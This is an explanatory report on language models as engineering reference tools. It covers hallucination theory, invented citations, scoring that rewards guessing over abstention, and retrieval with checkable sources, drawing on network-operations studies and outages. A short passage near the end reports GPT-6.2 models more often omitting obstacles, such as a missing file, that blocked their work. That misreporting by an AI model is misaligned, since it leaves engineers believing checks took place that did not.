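# Language models as reference tools in safety-relevant engineering: unsupported answers, invented citations and checkable sources

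## What it means to use a language model as a technical reference

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini let anyone put questions to one. Engineers now ask them questions that they used to take to a manual, a standard or a colleague, such as what a setting does, which command shows a fault, or how much load a part can carry. The replies come within seconds and are often right. Some are wrong but written in the same assured tone, and some of the wrong ones cite a document that does not exist, or a real one that does not address the point.

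A manual is a fixed record written by the manufacturer, so two engineers who open the same page of the same edition read the same number. A language model composes each answer afresh from statistical patterns it learned in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes the first stage of that training as learning to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Developers usually build in some randomness too, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

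A language model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns in its training text, but those patterns are a poor guide to arbitrary facts that seldom appear there. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a title, a university and a year, but none gave the correct title or year. A library catalogue would have returned the right entry or none. Someone with a technical question can usually see when a lookup has failed, but a model's wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

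Many assistants now have a search step, known as retrieval, that helps by fetching passages from the web or a company's own files for the model to answer from. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT relies on its training alone when search is off and can cite current web pages when search is on, which is the default. RPI Library's *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a university help page, dates the worst of the made-up citations to late 2022 through most of 2024, before ChatGPT could look things up. The librarians add that citations still go wrong because the search engine is out of date, a site blocks it, or the summary is faulty. Blocked sites matter in engineering because many standards cost money and many vendors keep their manuals behind a login. Even with the right page, the model still writes the answer itself, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues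 apply their analysis of errors to models with search as well.

### Explaining, advising and acting

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what chances there are to catch it before it affects equipment. If an engineer asks how a routing protocol works, textbooks, colleagues and later experience can correct a misunderstanding. If the engineer asks which value to enter and then enters it, a wrong answer becomes a wrong setting on a working machine. The riskiest arrangement is one where the assistant has permission to change the equipment itself, without anyone entering the value.

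In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), Nakamura and Eguchi describe giving a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building a network of about 700 devices for a Tokyo trade exhibition in 2025. When the exchanges were sorted by topic, requests for explanation made up 44% of those from junior engineers. The senior staff who ran the network leaned towards live work, with checking equipment and tracing faults making up 37.9% of their exchanges. The chatbot could log in to devices and run commands that read their state. It could also have changed their settings, but the researchers disabled that ability for fear of disrupting the exhibition. As an example of the risk, they imagine an operator who complains that the network is slow and an assistant that offers to reboot every router on the path.

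Government guidance makes a similar distinction. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, joined seven other agencies in advising operators of power plants, waterworks and similar sites on using AI. The agencies are fairly comfortable with passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the site's normal procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with active systems that influence control directly, because a problem can grow before any operator notices it.

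This report covers the use of language models to explain and advise, as a reference book does. It discusses models that act on equipment only for comparison. The boundary between advice and action is thin, however, because an engineer who pastes an assistant's commands into a device without reading them is in effect letting the assistant operate it.

### Networks, and what depends on them

Most of the engineering evidence comes from network operations, the work of keeping computer and telephone networks running. A router passes data from one network to another and chooses the path, following a set of instructions called its configuration. Engineers often read and change the configuration through a command line, a text window where they type one command at a time. Each manufacturer, or vendor, supplies its own operating system with its own commands. To see the table of routes for IPv6, the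 newer type of internet address, an engineer types "show route table inet6.0" on a Juniper router and "show route ipv6 unicast" on some Cisco ones. A trouble ticket is the written record of a fault or task, from the first report to the repair.

Both people and language models can easily make mistakes with the vendor systems. One of the Tokyo engineers asked for basic commands for a Cisco 8000 router, and the chatbot gave commands for IOS XE, a Cisco operating system that this router does not run. Nakamura and Eguchi also found that the chatbot often produced wrong configurations for devices whose documentation is not public.

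Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, tested what happens when an engineer trusts a chatbot's reply. He gave the free versions of three chatbots the same diagram of six routers in two connected networks, asked each once for the configurations, and pasted the commands into simulated routers. He then compared each router's table of reachable destinations with the one produced by a hand-built configuration. ChatGPT's commands filled all six tables correctly. With Gemini's, the two border routers worked, but the other four had only a third of the entries they needed, because the border routers did not pass routes from the other network on to their own. With the commands from Mistral's Le Chat, every router had about a sixth of its entries. One small test network and one attempt per chatbot are too little evidence for a ranking,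 but all three chatbots supplied commands for every router, and it took a test to find out which set worked.

Engineering is safety-relevant, in the sense used here, when a technical mistake can lead to physical harm, either directly or by stopping a service that somebody's safety depends on. The agencies' guidance uses "safety" more narrowly, for physical safety around systems that control physical processes, such as dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. A telephone network falls outside that definition, but people can still be harmed when an ambulance call fails, or when a hospital or the control room of a power grid loses its connection. A missing route is therefore harmless in a simulation, but in a real network its effect on safety depends on what the network carries.

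In September 2025, during a routine upgrade of a firewall (a device that filters traffic), the network of the Australian operator Optus stopped connecting many calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The failure lasted almost 14 hours. Manekar and Lahiri (2025), in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*, report that 605 people sought emergency help in that time, that about three quarters of the calls did not connect, and that two of the failed calls ended in deaths. The Australian regulator, ACMA, has since taken the company to court over 1,005 alleged breaches. In the announcement of the case, ACMA's chair called access to emergency calls "the most important public safety responsibility telecommunications providers have" (ACMA, 2026).

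Other operators have had outages like the one at Optus. The Canadian operator Rogers lost its whole network in July 2022 after a change to one filter in its routing configuration. According to CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, the company had downgraded the change to low risk, contrary to industry norms, which call for laboratory tests first. A flood of data then crashed the core routers, and the outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, according to BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes*. In July 2026, faulty time-keeping equipment at Telstra, Australia's largest operator, disrupted trains, payments and emergency calls. Telstra then checked on 395 customers who had been unable to reach Triple Zero, and six of them needed help from the emergency services, according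 to Xinhua's *Australian telco giant works to fix emergency call issue after major outage* (2026). The reported causes of the three outages were ordinary ones, namely a missed step, a change with the wrong risk rating and a broken component. Two of the three involved details that an engineer might now ask an assistant about.

### Five answers to one question

In this invented example, an engineer has to connect a new switch, a device that joins machines within one network. The switch is a Q40 running software release 7, and the engineer needs to know the largest frame, or unit of data, that it accepts. The true limit is 9,216 bytes. If neighbouring devices send larger frames, the switch discards them but still forwards small ones, so the link passes a simple test and then stalls on large transfers. An assistant might reply in any of these ways, each time in one confident sentence.

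| Answer | Reference given | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 9,216 bytes | Q40 hardware guide, release 7, page 31 | The page lists a limit of 9,216 bytes |
| 9,216 bytes | None | Nothing to look up |
| 9,600 bytes | "Q40 Large Frame Design Note" | No such document exists |
| 9,600 bytes | Q40 hardware guide, release 7, page 58 | The page covers how to switch large frames on, with no maximum |
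| 9,000 bytes | Q40 hardware guide, release 5, page 29 | The page lists 9,000 bytes, the limit before a later release raised it |

A source *supports* a statement when, read on its own, it establishes that statement. Page 31 of the current guide supports the figure of 9,216 bytes. Page 58 does not support 9,600, although it is a real page on the right subject and would pass a quick check. The old guide establishes that the limit was 9,000 bytes under release 5, but it doesn't establish the limit under release 7, which runs on the switch the engineer asked about.

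All three wrong figures are *hallucinations*, which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, under which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. By that definition, an assistant that faithfully copied 9,000 bytes from the old guide would not be hallucinating. The broader definition suits engineering better, because the switch behaves according to its real limit wherever the wrong number came from.

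The design note is an *invented reference*, a citation to a document, clause or page that does not exist. Invented references are easier to count than other errors because, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, "A cited reference exists or it does not." They checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that four large collections would take in 146,932 invented ones in 2025. Their method looks for titles that match no known work, so it would miss an engineering reference that cites a genuine standard for a clause it does not contain. Chatbots can also invent records other than publications. When one of the Tokyo engineers asked for the trouble tickets assigned to a certain organisation, the chatbot listed only fictitious tickets, and Nakamura and Eguchi could not find out why.

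The remaining case is the correct figure with no reference. An *unsupported answer* is one that the model states as fact without adequate evidence, whether or not it is true. Real switches often have a limit of 9,216 bytes, so a model trained on no Q40 documents could produce that number and be right. It could also have learned the number from the Q40 guide. The engineer sees the same sentence in both cases, so neither the missing citation nor the correct answer shows whether the model had adequate evidence. An engineer who tries the number and finds that it works may therefore be wrong to trust the next answer more.

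Some of these errors also take more work to catch than others. A search of the vendor's website should expose the design note, but checking page 58 means opening and reading it. To catch the old guide, the engineer must both read the page and know which release the switch runs. Reading the page alone would wrongly reassure even a careful engineer. People made this kind of mistake with documents long before they had assistants. At Optus, engineers from the contractor Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that had no automatic step for diverting traffic before the equipment went offline, and three engineers reviewed the choice without noticing the problem. The official review blamed a lack of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog commentary on that review, objects that the engineer on duty carried out the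 approved document correctly. The objection seems right on this point, and it also applies to assistants, since following a reference correctly doesn't prevent errors if it is the wrong reference.

An assistant can also decline to answer. In Tokyo, an engineer asked the chatbot for links that were running a certain protocol but did not have a maximum frame size of 9,000 bytes. The chatbot built faulty commands, and the routers returned nothing useful. Instead of giving a false answer, it replied that the commands had not worked and that somebody should look into why.

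### Three views and five disputed questions

Some researchers want more replies of that kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward guessing when they score their models, and should reward admissions of ignorance instead. Others would leave the model as it is and check each answer against outside evidence, whether a page the engineer can read or a test on the network. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies go furthest, at least for industrial control, judging that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The choice between these views depends on five disputed questions: how often models still invent references, whether the real sources they cite support their answers, how accurately assistants find faults in networks, whether engineers check what they are told, and what error rate would be acceptable and how anyone could demonstrate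 it.

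## Why models answer when they do not know, and the case for rewarding abstention

The case for rewarding models when they admit ignorance rests on a theory of why they give wrong answers, set out in September 2025 by Kalai and colleagues, three of them from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech. According to the theory, a model learns to predict the next word during pretraining, and the statistics of that task lead it to produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. During post-training, developers adjust the model to make it useful and truthful, but most of the tests they use give no credit for abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or an "I don't know".

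### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues explain errors that arise in pretraining by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that any language model can be used to judge statements, and that a well-calibrated model that judges badly must also make errors when it writes. Decades of research have shown what causes errors in yes-or-no classification, and the same causes can explain errors in writing.

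To make this exact, take every plausible text that a model might produce on some subject and divide the collection into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A pretrained model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E. The training text contains no errors, by assumption. Now set the model a judging test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Its error rate in writing then has a lower bound:

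error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The misjudgement rate is the share of test items that the model puts in the wrong class.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when one right answer has many wrong rivals, as a birthday has 364.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. A calibrated model's confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. δ is a weaker check at a single cut-off. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the texts it would accept and the share of the training text that they make up.

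The factor of 2 arises because all the errors together make up half of the test, so each one counts for 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it also produces that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its weight in the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. If δ is small, it produces rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training text. Valid texts can make up only a small share of this output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

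The imaginary Q40 switch illustrates the bound. Suppose release 7.2 of its software set a certain timer to 47 seconds, and a model has seen nothing from which it could work this out. Any whole number from 1 to 100 looks plausible, so there is one valid answer and 99 errors. The model therefore gives each number a probability of 1 in 100. That is just under the cut-off of 1 in 99, so as a judge it rejects every number, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. No text is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/99, or 98.99%, and the model's actual error rate is 99%.

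A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because δ would be large, since the training text gives a number where the model never does. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the training text, which tends to keep δ small. If δ were far from zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together would improve the predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. The theory therefore predicts errors from a model that has done well at pretraining, but a finished product can still avoid them by abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues stress. Their example is a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

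### Facts that appear once

The bound depends on how many facts a model has no way of knowing. Nobody can list the facts missing from a training set, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate their share. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains the method in its mathematical supplement: the chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the fraction of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the entries in a fault log describe faults that occur nowhere else in it, about a fifth of future entries will probably describe faults that the log does not contain.

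Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N the number of examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term in N lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and by about half a point with a billion. If 20% of the birthdays in a large training set appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear many times. The bound is close to the best possible, since the paper describes a training method whose error rate is barely higher than s. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely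 support the relationship.

Suppose that a single release note in the training text mentions the Q40's timer. The model may well have memorised it. But the share of firmware details that appear only once can be used to estimate how often engineers will ask about details that don't appear at all. If a fifth of the details in the training text appear in only one document, then about a fifth of the details that engineers ask for probably appear in none, and on those the model can only guess or abstain. This assumes that engineers ask about details in the same proportions as the text mentions them. They more likely ask about the obscure ones, which would push the error rate up.

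Some errors have causes other than rarity. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model was not missing any facts, but models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

### Why later training does not cure it

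Post-training reduces false statements, including many popular misconceptions that a model picked up from its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance scores higher on average than abstaining, so under this scoring a model should never abstain, however uncertain it is.

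The researchers found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to mark answers out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, so even there a hallucinated answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

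Search supplies many missing facts, but when it finds nothing useful, the same scoring still rewards a guess. Some questions also have no findable answer, so accuracy can't reach 100% and there will always be questions on which a model must either guess or abstain.

### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers, as some examination boards have done. They would add an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence is above a target, t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives this average for three levels of confidence.

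| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

Penalising errors is an old idea. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the questions of the main tests that developers compete on, instead of in a separate hallucination test that few people look at. Without a stated penalty, no single habit of answering suits every user. A made-up expansion of an abbreviation does little harm, but a made-up load limit for a lift could do a great deal. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess in a quiz but abstain rather than guess a load limit.

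The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric" and adds an experiment with four models from different companies. The researchers wanted to know which kind of scoring would lead a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, alone | Ordinary accuracy, with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
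|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would drop it. When the instructions stated a penalty for errors, it raised every score. It even helped slightly when the instructions told the model to guess freely, because the second step then picked the better of the two answers. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini when told that errors carried no penalty, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, because its earlier abstentions had hidden some correct answers.

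The experiment changed only the instructions given to existing models. It supports the claim that current scoring discourages a useful safeguard, but it does not test the effect of training models under the new scoring.

### Inside the model

The theory treats a model as a list of probabilities and does not explain how it comes to answer or decline. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They examined features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default, so the model answers.

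The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers strengthened the model's "known answer" features during the Batkin question, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty.

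The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name. Its "known name" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

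This account covers only part of what happens. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and changes often had to be much larger than the natural activity to have an effect. The account also concerns only one small model from 2024. Still, it fits the theory well, since post-training can evidently give a model a habit of declining, and that habit fails at a particular point. It also suggests a danger for engineers. If product names work as people's names do, a familiar name such as "Cisco" or "Juniper" could stop the model from declining a question about a router it knows nothing about, though the Anthropic experiments did not test that.

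### Technical questions that invite a guess

Technical reference work is full of arbitrary facts. Nobody can derive a default timer, a port number or the meaning of an alarm code from general principles, and many such details appear in only one manual. Abbreviations are similar. The *Nature* paper reports a November 2025 test in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three searched the web, and none asked for the context, as a colleague probably would have.

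Similar products create a different problem. Two vendors, or two releases from one vendor, may use the same commands in nine cases out of ten. A model that has learned the common pattern will give a correct answer in those nine and an equally fluent wrong one in the tenth, as happened when the chatbot in Tokyo gave commands for the wrong Cisco operating system. The engineer may also not say which release they are using. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an error, because nobody can judge the answer from the question alone. The best reply would be to ask which release the engineer means, but right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for that either.

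Some questions rest on a false premise. If an engineer asks which command turns on a feature that the Q40 does not have, any command is a wrong answer, and so is an abstention that leaves the engineer believing the feature exists. Models have improved at handling such questions but still mishandle some of them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. It reports that, on a test Anthropic had deliberately made harder, the model dealt honestly with false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

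A language model can learn the form of a reference more easily than its content. A citation of a standard consists of an issuing body, a number, a year and a clause, and a model that has read thousands of them can produce one that looks perfect. But whether clause 7.3.2 exists, and what it says, are arbitrary facts that the model may rarely have seen. Rarity can't fully explain invented references, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations even though authors publicise their work and most publications appear in many places. They suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores references, since a plain database of titles would be more reliable. Engineering documents may be worse off because they are also mentioned in fewer places, as few people list a vendor's installation guide on a personal web page.

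### The case for abstention, and objections to it

An engineer who gets "I don't know" loses a few seconds and knows to look elsewhere, as after a failed lookup in a manual. Everyone who uses the model sees this warning, including people who never check its answers. Abstaining also need not lose many right answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave 4.6 fewer right answers per hundred questions than o4-mini and 56 fewer wrong ones, so it avoided about twelve errors for each right answer lost. Few engineers would refuse that trade for answers used in working equipment.

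The scoring rule works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right, and current evidence suggests that models do this poorly. When the instructions in the *Nature* experiment stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Those penalties correspond to confidence targets of 75% and 90%, which are modest for engineering. Published plots for GPT-4 show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025.

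A model may still contain information about whether its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict this. The question is whether training can get models to act on that information. Better calibration scores would not settle the matter, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each marked "0% confident", would have a perfect score, and a hurried engineer might still copy one of those answers.

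Abstention can also make an assistant less useful. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions. On a multilingual test of facts, Claude Mythos Preview replied "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got only 12.1% wrong, so it got at most a third right. Those tests use deliberately hard questions, so an engineer would see fewer refusals in daily work. But somebody repairing a network at night may prefer a likely guess, clearly labelled, to no answer, especially if the command only reads a device's state and would do no harm if wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories of right, wrong and abstain are too simple. For example, the most helpful reply about the Q40 might be that the frame limit was 9,000 bytes under release 5 and that the model has no information on release 7. Users also seldom state a confidence target, so a model that behaves well when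 told the penalty for a wrong answer may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

For technical reference, the most important objection is that abstention protects engineers when a model doesn't know the answer but does little when it has learned one that is wrong or out of date. The theory assumes training text without errors, and Kalai and colleagues add only that the mistakes in real text should lead to higher error rates. Suppose that fifty web pages repeat the Q40's old limit of 9,000 bytes and one release note gives the new limit of 9,216. A model that gives the old figure with high confidence is consistent with most of the text it learned from. A penalty would not make it abstain, because its confidence is high, and the safeguard would not help, because both attempts would probably agree on 9,000. Tests with penalties could expose the mistake only if the people who wrote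 them had the current figure.

### What recent models score

Published scores differ widely because the tests measure different things. According to Aigazine's report on the system card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.8% of its claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%. The error rate per response matters more to an engineer who reads whole answers, since one wrong value can spoil an otherwise correct procedure.

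AA-Omniscience, run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions and gives credit for admitting uncertainty. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly; the rest are abstentions and partial answers. GPT-5.4 got about half the questions right and had a hallucination rate close to 89%, according to Aigazine. For the newer GPT-5.5, Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means that it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and only about 6% partially or not at all. Live in the Future also lists hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the three on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability. Models of similar ability thus differ greatly in how often they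 guess when they do not know, which suggests that developers have more control over guessing than over what a model knows.

All those models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance (recorded in Claimer's *Public evidence library*). Users can't work out from this relative figure how many false claims remain. There is less public evidence about the autumn's models. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a single test in its section on hallucinations, based on cases that users had flagged. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of test items.

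GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Developers who tried it complained of more hallucinations, among other faults, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. These first impressions are a reason to run tests but can't replace them.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A network engineer might ask an assistant to compare a router's settings with the site's approved configuration. If that file is missing and the assistant reports on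 the settings without saying so, every sentence in the report may be true, but the engineer will still believe that the comparison took place. A penalty for false statements would not address this unless graders also counted omissions.

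## The case for checking answers against documents and against the network

Rewarding a model for abstaining does little to stop it from confidently stating an outdated frame limit. Supporters of outside checks start from this problem and give the model's confidence very little weight. They would accept a limit of 9,216 bytes because the current hardware guide gives that figure, or a new configuration because a copy of the network still works with it. They propose both kinds of check because engineers ask for facts, which they can check in a document, and for changes, which they can test.

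### From a question to a cited answer

*TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each retrieval step in a system for searching the specifications of 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. These specifications often run to hundreds of pages, and 3GPP publishes them in numbered releases.

The system first splits the documents into passages. Many systems cut the text at a fixed length, which can separate a limit from the condition attached to it. TelcoAI cuts at section headings, or at subsection headings when a section is too long, and labels every passage with its specification number, release and version.

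When a question arrives, a language model breaks it into as many as three smaller ones, and the system searches for each. It scores passages in two ways. An embedding model turns the question and the passage into lists of 1,024 numbers, which lie close together when the two texts have similar meanings. A method called BM25 looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The final score is an equal mix:

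score = 0.5 × closeness in meaning + 0.5 × overlap in words

Technical questions need search by both meaning and word overlap. An engineer may ask about the "largest frame" when the manual has a section on "maximum transmission unit", and only a search by meaning would connect the two. But an embedding model represents "Q40" and "Q45" almost identically, so word overlap is better for telling them apart.

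The system takes the 40 best passages, drops any that come from a different release or specification than the question mentions, and passes the best five to the model. The model writes an answer from them and names the documents it used.

### Citing while writing, and adding citations afterwards

There are two ways to attach citations to an answer. A model can add them while it writes the answer, with a marker after each statement. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes this as efficient, because it takes a single pass, but dependent on how well the model follows formatting instructions. Alternatively, the model can write its answer without citations, and a later step finds sources for it. In the workflow in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), that step searches for documents using the question and the finished answer, checks the statements against what it finds, and edits those that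 lack support.

Suppose a model answers the Q40 question from memory with 9,600 bytes, and a later step adds citations. A good step would find page 31 of the hardware guide and correct the figure to 9,216. A poor one would cite page 58 for the wrong figure, although that page covers large frames without giving a maximum. Adding citations afterwards is risky because the search starts from an existing answer and looks for a source to support it.

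Adding citations after an answer was written worked somewhat better than citing along the way when Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using four collections of questions and claims. Two annotators from a university library judged samples of the output, and passed an answer only if the cited evidence supported every claim in it. Answers with citations added afterwards passed 78% of the time, against 69% for those with citations written along the way. The annotators also found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of cases. Those rates are alarming, but the averages include methods without retrieval, and nearly all the tests used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

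The choice between citing while writing and adding citations afterwards involves a trade-off between correctness and coverage that the averages don't show. On FEVER, a collection of single claims to verify, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but found only 27% of the relevant sources. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and found 74% of the sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes work and citing while writing for strict checks of individual claims. Looking up one value in one manual is closer to a strict check, while a repair procedure that draws on several manuals needs the wider coverage. However, retrieval mattered more than the timing of the citations. On FEVER, it raised the correctness score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

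### What technical standards demand

Ordinary retrieval finds passages that resemble the question. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is often insufficient for mobile-network standards. General-purpose models tend to mix up releases, and many questions need several documents at once. A clause may also refer to another clause in the same or a different specification, to a whole specification, or to a figure. The clause with the missing condition may share few words with the question.

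Ghosh and colleagues tested TelcoAI on 41 questions from experts, covering 12 specifications in Releases 16 to 19. About 60% of the questions needed one document, 25% needed several, and 15% required a comparison between versions. The main measure was recall, the share of points in the expert's answer that also appeared in the system's answer. The researchers started with plain retrieval and added one component at a time.

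| System, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Recall |
|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 0.42 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.63 |
| Splitting at section headings | 0.72 |
| Expanding the question | 0.74 |
| Adding the parent section of each passage found | 0.75 |
| Combining meaning and word overlap | 0.78 |
| Re-ranking the passages | 0.79 |
| Filtering by release and specification | 0.82 |
| Including figures and tables | 0.87 |

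With 41 questions, a gain of one or two points could be due to chance. The larger gains came from following the document's structure, filtering out the wrong release, and including figures and tables. A language model describes each figure or table, and the system stores the description with the surrounding text so that a search can find it. The best earlier system, Chat3GPP, reached 0.75.

The choice of model made little difference once the model could use the documents. Mistral Large 2 had a recall of 0.22 on its own and 0.83 inside TelcoAI, four points behind Claude. This is probably the best evidence for checking answers against documents, because it suggests a company can gain more from organising its manuals than from waiting for a better model.

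Recall doesn't measure what else an answer contains. An automated check traced 92% of the claims in TelcoAI's answers to the retrieved passages and classed 5% as hallucinations. But precision, the share of the system's claims that matched the expert's answer, was only 0.35. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to useful extra context, which is plausible given that most of the claims were traced to the passages. Even so, an engineer would have to read about three claims to find one that the expert included.

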